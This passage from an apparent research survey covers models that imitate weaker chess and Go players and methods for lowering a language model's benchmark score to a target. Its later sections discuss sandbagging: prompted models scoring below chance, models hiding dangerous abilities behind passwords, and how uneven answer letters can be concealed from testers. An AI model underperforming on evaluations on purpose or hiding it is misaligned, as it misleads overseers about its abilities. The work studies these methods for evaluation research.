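McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine such networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million Lichess games each. Each network receives the current position and the 12 plies before it, and Maia predicts the move with the highest probability. The researchers tested the networks on another 10,000 games from each band, excluding the first ten plies, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained.

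The same test was run on Stockfish at depths 1 to 15 and on eight versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training. A program that resembles players of one particular level should agree most often with players at that level, and less often with weaker or stronger ones. High agreement alone would not show this pattern.

| Program | Highest agreement | Rating band where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
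| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, intermediate version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, late version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

At every search depth, even depth 5, Stockfish matches more of the players' moves as their rating rises. Depths 11, 13 and 15 match almost the same share of moves at each rating, although they differ considerably in strength. The best Stockfish setting for predicting an 1100-rated player's moves is therefore one of the deepest searches, which plays far better than that player. Leela's match rates barely change with rating. The intermediate version matches about 40 percent of moves whether the players are rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

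As intended, each Maia network predicts moves best for players near the rating it was trained on, but its accuracy falls only slightly away from that peak. Maia's lowest accuracy, when the 1900 network predicts 1100-rated players, is 46 percent, as high as Leela's best. The 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65 percent of positions, so much of what they predict is common to amateurs at all these levels. The peaks also tend to be one rating band above the training games, perhaps because stronger players are easier to predict.

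Giving Maia the previous moves as input raised its agreement with human moves by about 3 points. Adding a small tree search, with ten simulations per move, lowered it by 5 to 10 points. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, although both systems matched humans' bad moves less often than their good ones.

### One network for all ratings

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions can change erratically from one rating to the next. In a given position, the 1300 and 1500 networks may predict the right move while the 1400 network predicts a wrong one. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings. The network sorts the ratings into 11 bands and uses them to adjust how much weight it gives to different features of the position. It uses the opponent's rating because people may play more cautiously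 against someone stronger. Its training also gave extra weight to games between unequal players, which Maia's training had excluded.

In 27 percent of a random sample of positions, the probability Maia-2 assigns to the correct move rises at every step up in rating, compared with 1 percent for the original Maia networks. The test is strict, since a single dip anywhere in the range counts as a failure. A realistic model would not score 100 percent, because stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in some endings.

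Maia-2 matched players' moves 53.25 percent of the time, averaged over three rating groups, compared with 51.39 percent for the best single Maia network used at every level. Using the best Maia network for each group raises Maia's average to 52.4 percent and reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. In the lowest group, with ratings up to 1600, Maia-2 leads the 1100 network by only 0.2 points. Its main advantage for weakening is therefore that its strength can be adjusted more smoothly, although the network still contains what it learned about strong play when it imitates a beginner.

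### Allie's small amount of search

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treat a chess game as text, with each move as a token. They started their program, Allie, from the weights of a small language model and trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think, and who will win. It also resigns when it predicts that a person would.

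Allie receives each rating as a mixture of two learned signals, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. A rating of 1500 is 60 percent the 500 signal and 40 percent the 3000 signal. The designer can therefore choose any rating in between, and the network can use what it learned from nearby ratings even if few games have that exact rating.

The program can also search a little, using its predictions of human moves and results. The number of simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50. Searching raised agreement with human moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent but had a large effect on strength. Zhang and colleagues calculated each version's performance rating from 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A perfectly adjusted version would perform at its opponents' rating.

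| Version | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, no search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, 50 simulations every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, search scaled to thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

The version with scaled search has the better average because it does much better against experts. At a rating of 1100, however, it is about 96 points too strong, compared with 34 for Allie without search, so a designer who only wants weak opponents has little reason to add the search. Players praised Allie for making human-looking mistakes, but several complained of late blunders and of long pauses when only one move made sense. They all knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their opinions.

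### History, the clock and instructions in words

Maia-2 uses only the current position as input. The position is nearly all a player needs to find the best move, but earlier moves can reveal a plan or habit that helps predict what a person will do. Later programs therefore included earlier moves again.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, whose network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Each token records what stands on its square now and what stood there in the seven previous positions. An additional mechanism uses the position to adjust how strongly squares influence each other, so that a rook's square is linked to the squares the rook could move to. The network predicts a move as a pair of squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it enters. As in Allie, the network attaches the players' ratings to every square as a mixture of two signals,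 one for weak play and one for strong play.

Maia-3 was trained on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all levels counted equally. It reached 57.1 percent agreement on Allie's test set without any search, the highest published figure among these programs. It has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million, and a version with 5 million still reached 55.4 percent. Using more than seven earlier positions brought no significant gain. Its lead over the earlier programs grows with the players' rating, so it is smallest for weak players, who matter most here.

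Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, tested how much move history and the clock contribute. Otter receives the last 20 moves, the type of game and the share of thinking time remaining. Its test set has 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, divided equally among 11 rating bands.

| Information given to Otter | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Position and ratings | 47.6% |
| The same, with the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
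| The same, with the clock as well | 55.2% |

Both additions helped in every rating band. Tarun Kumar S concludes that earlier models are limited mainly by their lack of history. But Maia-2 doesn't use history either, and its reported score is 53.25 percent, well above Otter's 47.6 percent without history. Some of Otter's gain may come from history compensating for weaker processing of the position.

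The comparison with Maia-2 is also loose, because Maia-2's 53.25 percent comes from a different test set. Otter's test set includes the first ten plies of each game, which are unusually hard for it to predict. Without them, Otter's agreement would be about 55.8 percent.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) accepts prompts in ordinary language, such as a request for a player of a certain rating who plays a certain opening. It keeps a strong Leela network unchanged and trains a second network that takes the prompt as input and adds corrections to Leela's calculations. The corrections start at zero, so training begins from Leela's play and gradually shifts it towards human play. UniMaia needed about 67 million plies of training data, compared with more than 9 billion for Maia-2.

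Setting a program's strength in words is less reliable than setting it with numbers. Small changes in phrasing can noticeably alter UniMaia's play. If a prompt asks for a rating far below those in the training data, the program partly returns to stronger play, probably because the unchanged Leela network still influences it. Lichess had no ratings below 600 in the training period, so the setting is least trustworthy at the lowest levels.

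### Comparing the agreement figures

Two studies, one by Monroe and colleagues and one by Siu and Istead, each tested several programs on the same positions, which is a fairer way to compare them than using each program's own headline figure. The blitz column gives published results on Allie's test set of 884,049 positions from 2022. The two rerun columns give Siu and Istead's results on that test set and on 127,852 rapid positions from Maia-2's test set.

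| Program | Allie's blitz set | Allie's blitz set, rerun | Maia-2's rapid set, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 51.6% | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 56.4% | 56.0% |
| UniMaia | – | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | – | – |

Allie's result on the blitz set changes by 0.7 points between the two tests, possibly because the rerun includes opening moves that the original left out. Differences of less than a point between papers therefore mean little. UniMaia comes close to Allie but does not beat it on either set. UniMaia scored higher on a third benchmark of varied written instructions, with 55.9 percent to Allie's 53.9, but the two programs received different information there.

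### A search steered towards a rank

For Go, Chen and colleagues kept the search and added a network, the strength estimator, to help the search find moves typical of a given rank. The estimator gives each move in a position a strength score, β. They trained it on 495,000 games by players of 11 ranks, from 9 dan down to 3–5 kyu.

A single move is weak evidence of rank, because weak players often play good moves. In training, the estimator therefore scores seven random moves from each rank and averages them. It then treats the ranks as competitors. If they are numbered from the strongest, the probability that rank i comes out ahead of all the ranks below it is

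e^(β_i) / Σ_(j≥i) e^(β_j),

where β_i is the average score for rank i. Between two ranks that average 1 and 0, the stronger wins with a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the true order of the ranks as likely as possible.

To estimate an unknown player's rank, the program averages the scores of that player's moves and picks the rank with the closest average. With 15 games, it was right more than 80 percent of the time. A conventional classifier reached only 49 percent with 100 games. The estimator also worked when trained on only the strongest and weakest ranks, though it then needed 38 games to pass 80 percent. This could help in games with few records of intermediate players.

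An AlphaZero-type search gives priority to moves with a high P(a), the network's probability for the move. The steered search replaces P(a) with

P(a) − c₁ · δ(a),

where δ(a) is the distance between the strength score found along that line and the typical score of the target rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and c₁ sets the weight of the penalty. The search gives less priority to moves that are too strong for the rank as well as to moves that are too weak. The target score changes over the course of a game, because the opening moves of weak and strong players look much the same to the estimator.

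The first version could not set the program's strength. At every rank setting, it won at most 6 percent of its games against a 5 dan opponent. A search explores moves that people almost never play, and an estimator trained only on human moves scores those moves unreliably. Chen and colleagues then added a twelfth rank, weaker than all the others, made of random legal moves. With this change, the win rate against the same opponent ranged from 74 percent at the 9 dan setting to 4 percent at 3–5 kyu.

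| Go program | Agreement with people | Strength can be set |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by visit counts (strength index z) | 42.56% | Yes |
| Search at full strength | 50.35% | No |
| Steered search without the random-move rank | 52.87% | No |
| Steered search with the random-move rank | 51.33% | Yes |

The steered search matched human moves almost 9 percentage points more often than the earlier method, but only 1 point more often than the program at full strength. Its main benefit is that it lowers the program's strength without reducing this agreement. At the weakest rank, it matched 48.2 percent of moves, compared with 36.6 percent for the earlier method. The program with the highest agreement couldn't be set to a chosen strength, which again shows that matching human moves and matching a chosen strength need separate tests. In chess, the steered search matched 47.25 percent of moves, about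 7 points more than the earlier method and slightly more than the full-strength search.

### Search with a penalty for unusual moves

Imitation without search works less well for strong players, who calculate more. According to Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, the strongest Maia network plays hundreds of Elo points below the players it learned from, except in very fast games. They add search but penalise it for departing from the human policy. If τ is the policy learned from people and π the policy the program will use, the program maximises

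Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π, τ), with KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. λ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The best policy under this rule gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose 70 percent of people play a natural move that wins 40 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent find a move that wins 60 percent of the time.

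| λ | Natural move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |

Unlike a quantilizer, this rule sets no fixed limit on how much more often the program can choose a move than people do. With a small enough λ, the program can choose a high-value move most of the time even if people very rarely play it.

Jacob and colleagues use this form of the penalty for Diplomacy, a game in which players move at the same time. For chess and Go, they use ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which already approximately solves a similar problem, with τ and π exchanged in the divergence. The designer only has to supply a human policy and choose the constant c, which sets how much weight the search gives to P(a). A larger c keeps the search closer to human play.

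Search with 50 simulations per move and the best value of c raised the Maia 1900 network's agreement with human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, and that of a network trained on professional Go games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. Maia 1100 gained only 0.2 percentage points, and setting c too low cut its agreement from 51.1 to 47.4 percent. A poor choice of c may explain why search seemed harmful when McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested it.

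Many settings improved both agreement and strength, and some of these versions won more than 90 percent of their games against the network without search. Like Allie's results, this suggests that search helps imitate experts but makes little difference when imitating weak players.

### When the imitator is stronger than its examples

By contrast, Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when the networks mostly choose the move they rate most likely. Weak players make different mistakes from one another, so the most popular move is often sound even though each player errs frequently.

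Suppose ten positions each offer one right move and one wrong move. In nine of them, 80 percent of players find the right move, but different players fail each time. The tenth is a trap, and 60 percent of players choose the wrong move. The table shows how often the players and three versions of a perfectly trained network would choose the right move. As in a language model, lowering the temperature T makes the network choose the most likely move more often.

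| | Nine ordinary positions | Trap | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Network, always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Network, sampling at T = 0.5 | 94% | 31% | 88% |
| Network, sampling at T = 1 | 80% | 40% | 76% |

If the program always plays the move its network rates most likely, it stops making the mistakes that only some players make and makes the mistake most of them share more often than they do. It becomes stronger overall, and its few remaining errors are all of one kind. A learner who knew the trap that causes this error could use it to beat the program every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which means choosing each move as often as the network predicts players would, restores both the players' error rate and their mix of errors, provided that the network's probabilities are accurate.

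Allie's games with people fit this explanation. Without search, Allie samples its moves at a temperature of 1, and it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100. A version that always played the most likely move performed at 1799 against the same group. But Zhang and colleagues had also set that version to imitate a player rated 2500, so choosing the most likely move explains only some of the difference. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a network trained on human games played better, at a low temperature, than the players in those games.

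A program that samples from the moves of a whole group lacks the consistency of a single player. One person may repeatedly overlook long bishop moves, while another misses knight forks. The program can make the first player's mistake on one move and the second player's on the next, so it errs as often as a typical player but has no lasting weakness for an opponent to discover. Access to earlier moves may help a little if they show what sort of player the program should imitate. Monroe and colleagues describe a more direct solution from earlier research, in which further training on one person's games makes a network better at predicting that person's moves.

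### Underpredicted blunders

Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and regards this as a limitation of all earlier models of human chess too. When a player blunders, Otter's top prediction is usually a sensible move. Tarun Kumar S attributes this to blunders being rare and therefore counting for little in training.

Part of the problem comes from looking only at the network's top prediction. Suppose 80 percent of players choose a sound move and the rest divide equally among ten blunders, so that each blunder has a probability of 2 percent. A network that had learned these probabilities exactly would never rank a blunder first, but it would blunder 20 percent of the time if it sampled its moves from them. The training method does not in itself make the probabilities of blunders too low, because average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match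 how often people choose each move.

Otter's probabilities for blunders may still be too low, because a network with limited capacity and data may well learn common moves better than rare ones. A tester could check this by adding up the probabilities that the network assigns to all blunders in a large set of positions, then comparing the total with the number of blunders people made there. Otter's error analysis does not report this comparison, so it is unclear whether sampling would fix the problem. If the total is too low, an opponent that samples its moves will still play too well, and raising the temperature to compensate will make absurd moves more likely along with natural mistakes.

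### Why agreement cannot reach 100 percent

People with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, so a program that predicts one move per position cannot match all of them. The highest possible agreement is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. Suppose 90 percent of players choose the same move in half the test positions, and in the other half they split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three moves. Even a perfect program could match the players' moves only 70 percent of the time.

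As with the strength index, a program that samples its moves matches human moves less often than one that always plays its likeliest move, even if it imitates people perfectly. On the blitz benchmark, Siu and Istead found that Allie matched 56.4 percent of human moves when it played its likeliest move and 44.1 percent when it sampled. Sampling also reproduces mistakes that few people make, so the lower figure does not mean that it makes Allie less realistic.

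Nobody knows the exact ceiling for these tests, because most positions after the opening occur only once and so give no direct count of what other players would have done. The ceiling also depends on what information the program is given. Two players who choose different moves in the same position may have different amounts of time left or may have been following different plans, so including the earlier moves and the clock makes some of the variation predictable. Identifying the player would make more of it predictable. The remaining variation is in what one person would do under the same conditions.

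The highest possible prediction accuracy is probably lower for weak players, because their choices vary more. Otter agrees with 49.5 percent of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4 percent of moves by those in the 1900s. This difference doesn't show that Otter imitates the weaker group less accurately. For players below 1100, the actual move is among the five that Otter rates most likely 86 percent of the time, so the program usually identifies the plausible choices even when it doesn't predict which one a particular player will make.

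## Lowering a language model's benchmark score to a target

A language model answering test questions has no opponent to calculate a rating from, so the natural target is a share of its normal score. Gan and colleagues tried four ways of lowering a model's score to such a target, then compared the weakened model's failures with those of a smaller model. Their 1,985 test items come in four formats.

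| Format | Items | Source | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 495 | Two public benchmarks | The final answer equals the reference answer |
| Code | 499 | Two public benchmarks | The program passes its tests |
| Reasoning | 492 | Two public benchmarks | The right letter out of four |
| Tool calls | 499 | Written for the study | The right function and arguments |

To make a tool call, the model writes the name of a function for an outside program to run, along with the values the function needs, such as a city and a date for a weather forecast.

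The model to be weakened was Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the weak reference was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On the reasoning questions, Qwen3.5-4B scores about 0.90 and Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.73.

Three of the methods are the ones most people would try first: telling the model to do worse, raising the temperature, and adding random noise to every weight matrix. The fourth trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Wherever the adapter applies, the model replaces its weight matrix W with

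W + α · B · A,

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while B and A at the size used here contain 32,000 each. Gan and colleagues trained B and A on the smaller model's answers. The dial is α. At 0 it gives the original model, at 1 the adapter as trained, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the training changed.

### Asking for a percentage

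The prompts instructed each model to answer a given percentage of the questions correctly and to treat this as a hard requirement. They stated that each question would come separately, so the model had to decide for each one whether to answer correctly. They also required a complete answer in the usual format, which prevented a model from lowering its score with blank replies. The table compares the results with the adapter's.

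| Requested | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.902 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.902 |
| 80% | about 0.90 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.722 |
| 60% | about 0.90 | 0.980 | 0.916 | 0.559 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.224 | 0.128 | 0.356 |
| 30% | – | 0.052 | 0.012 | – |
| 20% | – | 0.012 | – | 0.237 |

(The prompts asked for a percentage of all questions, whereas the adapter's targets are percentages of the original score. The two differ by 8 points at most, far less than the prompted models' misses.)

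The request had no effect on the small model's score. The two large models scored near their maximum for targets down to 60 percent, then fell far below the target when it was set lower. Their lowest score, 0.012, is so far below chance that they must have identified the right answers and avoided them.

The sudden drop may occur because the model sees one question at a time, though Gan and colleagues did not test this. The model can't count how many questions it has already got wrong, so to score 60 percent, it would have to fail at random on 40 percent of questions, or fail on the hardest 40 percent without having seen the rest. If it instead gives whichever answer the instruction makes more likely, right or wrong, it answers correctly when the target score is above half and wrongly when it is below. Chess networks that always play the most likely move lose the variety of human play in much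 the same way.

Telling a model how to answer each question works better than telling it to do badly overall, at least for getting wrong answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.546 on ten-option economics questions and 0.548 when told to underperform. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, it scored 0.024. That instruction gives the model a definite task on each question, but no way to aim for an intermediate score.

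The prompt's wording affects the score in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.976 when told to imitate a language model with one or two billion parameters, and the same when told to go with its first instinct. When told to answer as a beginner who often gets things wrong, it scored 0.32, with its answers spread over all four letters. Training data probably contains many more descriptions of pupils' mistakes than of small language models' mistakes, which may be part of the reason. The same beginner prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score only to 0.835.

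Naming a role without mentioning mistakes lowers the score even less. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak et al., 2026) gave three small reasoning models six roles, from kindergarten child to university teacher, and tested them on 1,568 exam questions from primary school to A-level. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.916 with no role and averaged 0.915 across the roles. When told to reply that it didn't know whenever a question was beyond its role, it dropped to 0.656. It answered 92 percent of the questions within its role and 43 percent of those above it. Failing mostly on harder questions is closer to how a real pupil performs than failing at random, but a pupil taking a multiple-choice exam usually guesses instead of declining to answer. The same instruction lowered another model, OLMo-3-7B, only from 0.859 to 0.848. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*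 (2025) likewise found that low-performing personas reduced accuracy in mathematics by different amounts in different models, and that OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99.0 percent.

Earlier work suggested more control over scores than this. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with finding in 2024 that leading models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, and that a model or the people running it could shape evaluation scores arbitrarily. Van der Weij and colleagues also trained password-locked models, which hide an ability until the user enters a password. Gan and colleagues' results are consistent with the first finding, since a prompt can lower a score, but they qualify the second, because setting the score at a chosen level in the models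 they tried required changing the weights and could not be done with a prompt.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature as far as 2.0 lowered Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning score by at most 13.4 points, which left it above the weak reference. Temperature has less effect when a model is confident in its answer. If the right letter leads each of the other three by 5 logits, the model picks it 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 80 percent of the time at 2. At ordinary settings, temperature may have no effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, and the share of fully correct answers changed by no more than 0.46 points in any of its four models.

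Other models are much more sensitive to temperature, but they don't get worse in a useful way. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On a ten-option benchmark that requires long reasoning, six models lost between 17 and 38 points from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the other seven lost at most 10. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger relative of Gan and colleagues' model, was among the six that lost the most. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which has the same base but different later training, lost 19.

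The fragile models lost accuracy because their text ran on until it hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. When Llama-3.1-8B did finish at a temperature of 1.3, its accuracy was within a point of its score on the same questions with no randomness. A model that writes hundreds of tokens before answering makes a random draw for each one, and one bad draw can ruin everything after it. The weakened system therefore sometimes answers competently and sometimes produces gibberish, unlike any smaller model. Discarding the least likely tokens before each draw restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so anyone who uses temperature to weaken a model also has to check whether their software does this by default. La Rosa used only 50 questions per benchmark, which is enough to establish losses this large but not to rank the models precisely.

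### Adding noise to the weights

As random noise in every weight matrix increased, Qwen3.5-4B's score moved by less than a point and then collapsed, with no usable range in between. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek's code models, whose performance held steady under small amounts of noise and dropped sharply under larger amounts. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so errors introduced in every layer can build up quickly once they are too large for later layers to absorb.

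In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in a model that names pictures, varying how many of the layer's units they disturbed and how strongly. Accuracy declined gradually as the disturbance became more severe. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 points, and the most severe left only 10 to 25 percent correct.

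Yang and colleagues used 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, as their weak reference. For each of 175 pictures, they compared how often the patients and the model made each kind of response. The rates were moderately correlated for six of eight categories, including correct names and errors of meaning such as "dog" for "cat", with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. They did not match for real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", or for invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because the model has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds. Nobody has shown that the method can hit a requested score. Still, the study shows that noise can weaken a model gradually if the designer limits where it goes, and that the model's errors can partly resemble those of a particular weak reference.

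### Reaching the target with an adapter

The adapter was the only one of Gan and colleagues' four methods to offer both a wide range and reasonable accuracy. They measured the reasoning score at several settings on half of the questions, used those measurements to choose a setting for each target score, and tested it on the other half.

| α | Accuracy on the first half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.887 |
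| 1.0 | 0.826 |
| 1.5 | 0.676 |
| 2.0 | 0.498 |

At α = 1, the adapter's trained strength, imitation has lowered the model's score, but it is still well above that of the smaller model whose answers it learned from. Increasing α to about 1.25, which exaggerates the effect of the training, brings the model close to the smaller model's accuracy.

For a target of 80 percent of the original score, the calibrated setting was 1.39, and the model's score missed the target by 1.1 points. For 60 percent, the setting was 1.90 and the miss was 2.6 points. The study's headline figure for score control, 1.9 points, is the average of just these two misses. The 40 percent target needed a setting beyond the measured range, and the 20 percent target could not be reached. With 245 questions in the test half, chance alone typically moves a score of 0.72 by about 3 points, so the result shows that the method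 works but doesn't establish that it is precise to 1.9 points.

Before settling on imitation, Gan and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for scoring near a requested accuracy. Three versions each changed the score by at most two points, one of them in the wrong direction. The model hardly ever made the deliberate mistakes that the reward was meant to encourage, so there were few to reinforce. Other rewards might work better.

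### The favourite letter

At matched accuracy, the weakened model solved 41% of the hard questions, while the weak reference solved only 15%. The weakened model's success also depended less on difficulty. The correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model solved it was −0.35 for the weakened model and −0.60 for the reference. Randomly spoiling the original model's answers until it reached a comparable score gave −0.27, so the adapter made failure depend on difficulty only slightly more than random spoiling did.

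The model's preference for D grew as the dial went up.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its most frequent letter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 0.734 | 28% (C) |
| Adapter, α = 1.25 | 0.753 | 46% (D) |
| Adapter, α = 2.0 | 0.498 | 74% (D) |
| Adapter, α = 3.5 | 0.227 | 94% (D) |

At the settings that weakened the model most, up to 97 percent of the errors that the adapter introduced were D answers. A model that always answers D would score 23.7 percent here, the share of questions whose correct answer is D. Pushing the setting further only makes the model choose D more consistently, so its score settles near 23.7 percent, which is why the 20 percent target was out of reach.

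Two Llama models changed in the same way when Gan and colleagues weakened them with smaller Llama teachers, except that both ended up choosing A. The answer key can't explain this difference, because all three models answered the same questions.

### A nearly constant shift

Gan and colleagues compared the logits of the four letters with the adapter on and off. At α = 0.5, D's logit rose by 1.14 on average, while those of A, B and C each fell by between 0.2 and 0.4. D's logit therefore rose by about 1.3 to 1.5 relative to each other letter, which multiplies its odds against each by roughly four. This changes the answer only where the original model was undecided. On the questions where the answer changed, the original model's top letter had led the second by an average of 1.07 in logits, compared with 4.99 on the rest.

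To test whether the shift causes the errors, the researchers estimated the average shift on half of the questions and subtracted it from the logits on the other half. At α = 2, this raised accuracy from 0.526 to 0.732, a little over half of the way back to the original 0.894, and reduced the share of D answers from 70 to 13 percent. They then shuffled the contents of the options while leaving the letters in place. The weakened model still answered D on 66.5 percent of the questions, so it was not following any particular content. Because D was always the last option, the shuffle doesn't show whether the model preferred the letter or the last place.

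The constant shift explains less of the lost accuracy at lower values of α. Subtracting it recovered 37 percent of the loss at α = 1 and 41 percent at 1.5. The weakened model's score matches the reference's at around 1.25, so most of the loss there must have another source, which the study doesn't identify. Results from a second adapter also suggest another source. At α = 0.5, both adapters raised D by almost the same amount, about 1.10, but accuracy fell from 0.894 to 0.707 with the second adapter and didn't fall with the main one.

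Gan and colleagues trained the second adapter to test whether the model had learned to favour one letter from its teacher, a smaller model whose answers were already spread fairly evenly over the letters. They asked a stronger teacher for wrong answers to questions the model was getting right, and kept these answers nearly even across the letters too. With this adapter, the model still answered D to every question at α = 1 and above. It also collapsed to a single letter with adapters of other sizes and with adapters restricted to the lower or upper layers. Penalizing uneven answers only changed which letter the model favoured.

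Gan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that favoring one answer letter on every question is the easiest way for a small adapter to lose accuracy. Learning which questions a weaker model would fail, and which wrong option it would choose, requires a different change for each kind of question. But some adapters trained on two of the four formats failed more naturally, and some trained on a single format avoided the collapse even above α = 1. They trained each configuration only once, so it isn't clear whether the choice of formats or chance variation between runs made the difference.

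### Letter preferences in other models

A prompt can produce the same habit without any training. Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each, and its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent. It answered E 51 percent of the time, and 50 percent of the time after the options were rotated to different letters. On the rotated questions, it scored 72 percent where E was right, far above its accuracy without the instruction, and 4 percent where A was right. Of the three models tested, only this one complied to any great extent.

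Genuinely weak models can also choose one answer letter disproportionately often. Gan and colleagues write that no genuinely weaker model shows this collapse, which is true of the twelve respondents in their study. But *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that unmodified Qwen3-0.6B answered A on 95 percent of 900 reading questions in Tajik, a language in which it has very little ability. Qwen3-1.7B, Gan and colleagues' weak reference, gave its most frequent letter 37 percent of the time in Tajik and 35 percent on questions in English.

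The difference probably comes from how the models answered. Saidzoda and colleagues took whichever letter had the highest probability straight after the question, whereas Gan and colleagues prompted the model to reason first. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reasoning first. They put the correct answer at the same letter on every question, once for each of the four letters, and compared the scores. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scores, in percentage points.

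| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

A strong preference for one letter is therefore unnatural for Qwen3-1.7B when it reasons before answering, as it did in Gan and colleagues' study, but could be natural when it answers directly. A fair comparison has to give the weakened model and the reference the same prompt. The table also doesn't show what would happen in a larger system, because Gan and colleagues weakened no model above nine billion parameters. Larger models generally start with less positional bias for an adapter to exaggerate.

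An even spread of answer letters is weak evidence that a low score is genuine, because someone who knows that a tester will count the letters can hide most of the unevenness that deliberate weakening causes.

### What human readers saw

Two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of error without knowing which system had produced each one. They agreed on 95.5 percent of them. For the reasoning questions, the share of each error type was almost the same.

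| | Computation | Method | Comprehension | No usable answer | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened model | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Weak reference | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence calculated directly from these rounded shares is about 0.016. Gan and colleagues report 0.00, apparently because the divergence is no larger than they would expect between two random halves of one system's errors.

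This is compatible with the preference for D. A reader judges one transcript at a time, and a misunderstood question looks the same whether the answer is B or D. The preference is visible only when someone counts the answer letters over many questions.

The agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. Gan and colleagues included a deliberately sabotaged system to check that the categories could reveal an unnatural failure. Its divergence from the weak reference was 0.21 for reasoning and tool calls combined, but only 0.024 for reasoning alone, so the categories hardly distinguish even the sabotaged system by its reasoning. The readers also never had to guess which system had written a transcript, so the study doesn't show whether a person could tell the systems apart.

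### Tool calls and code

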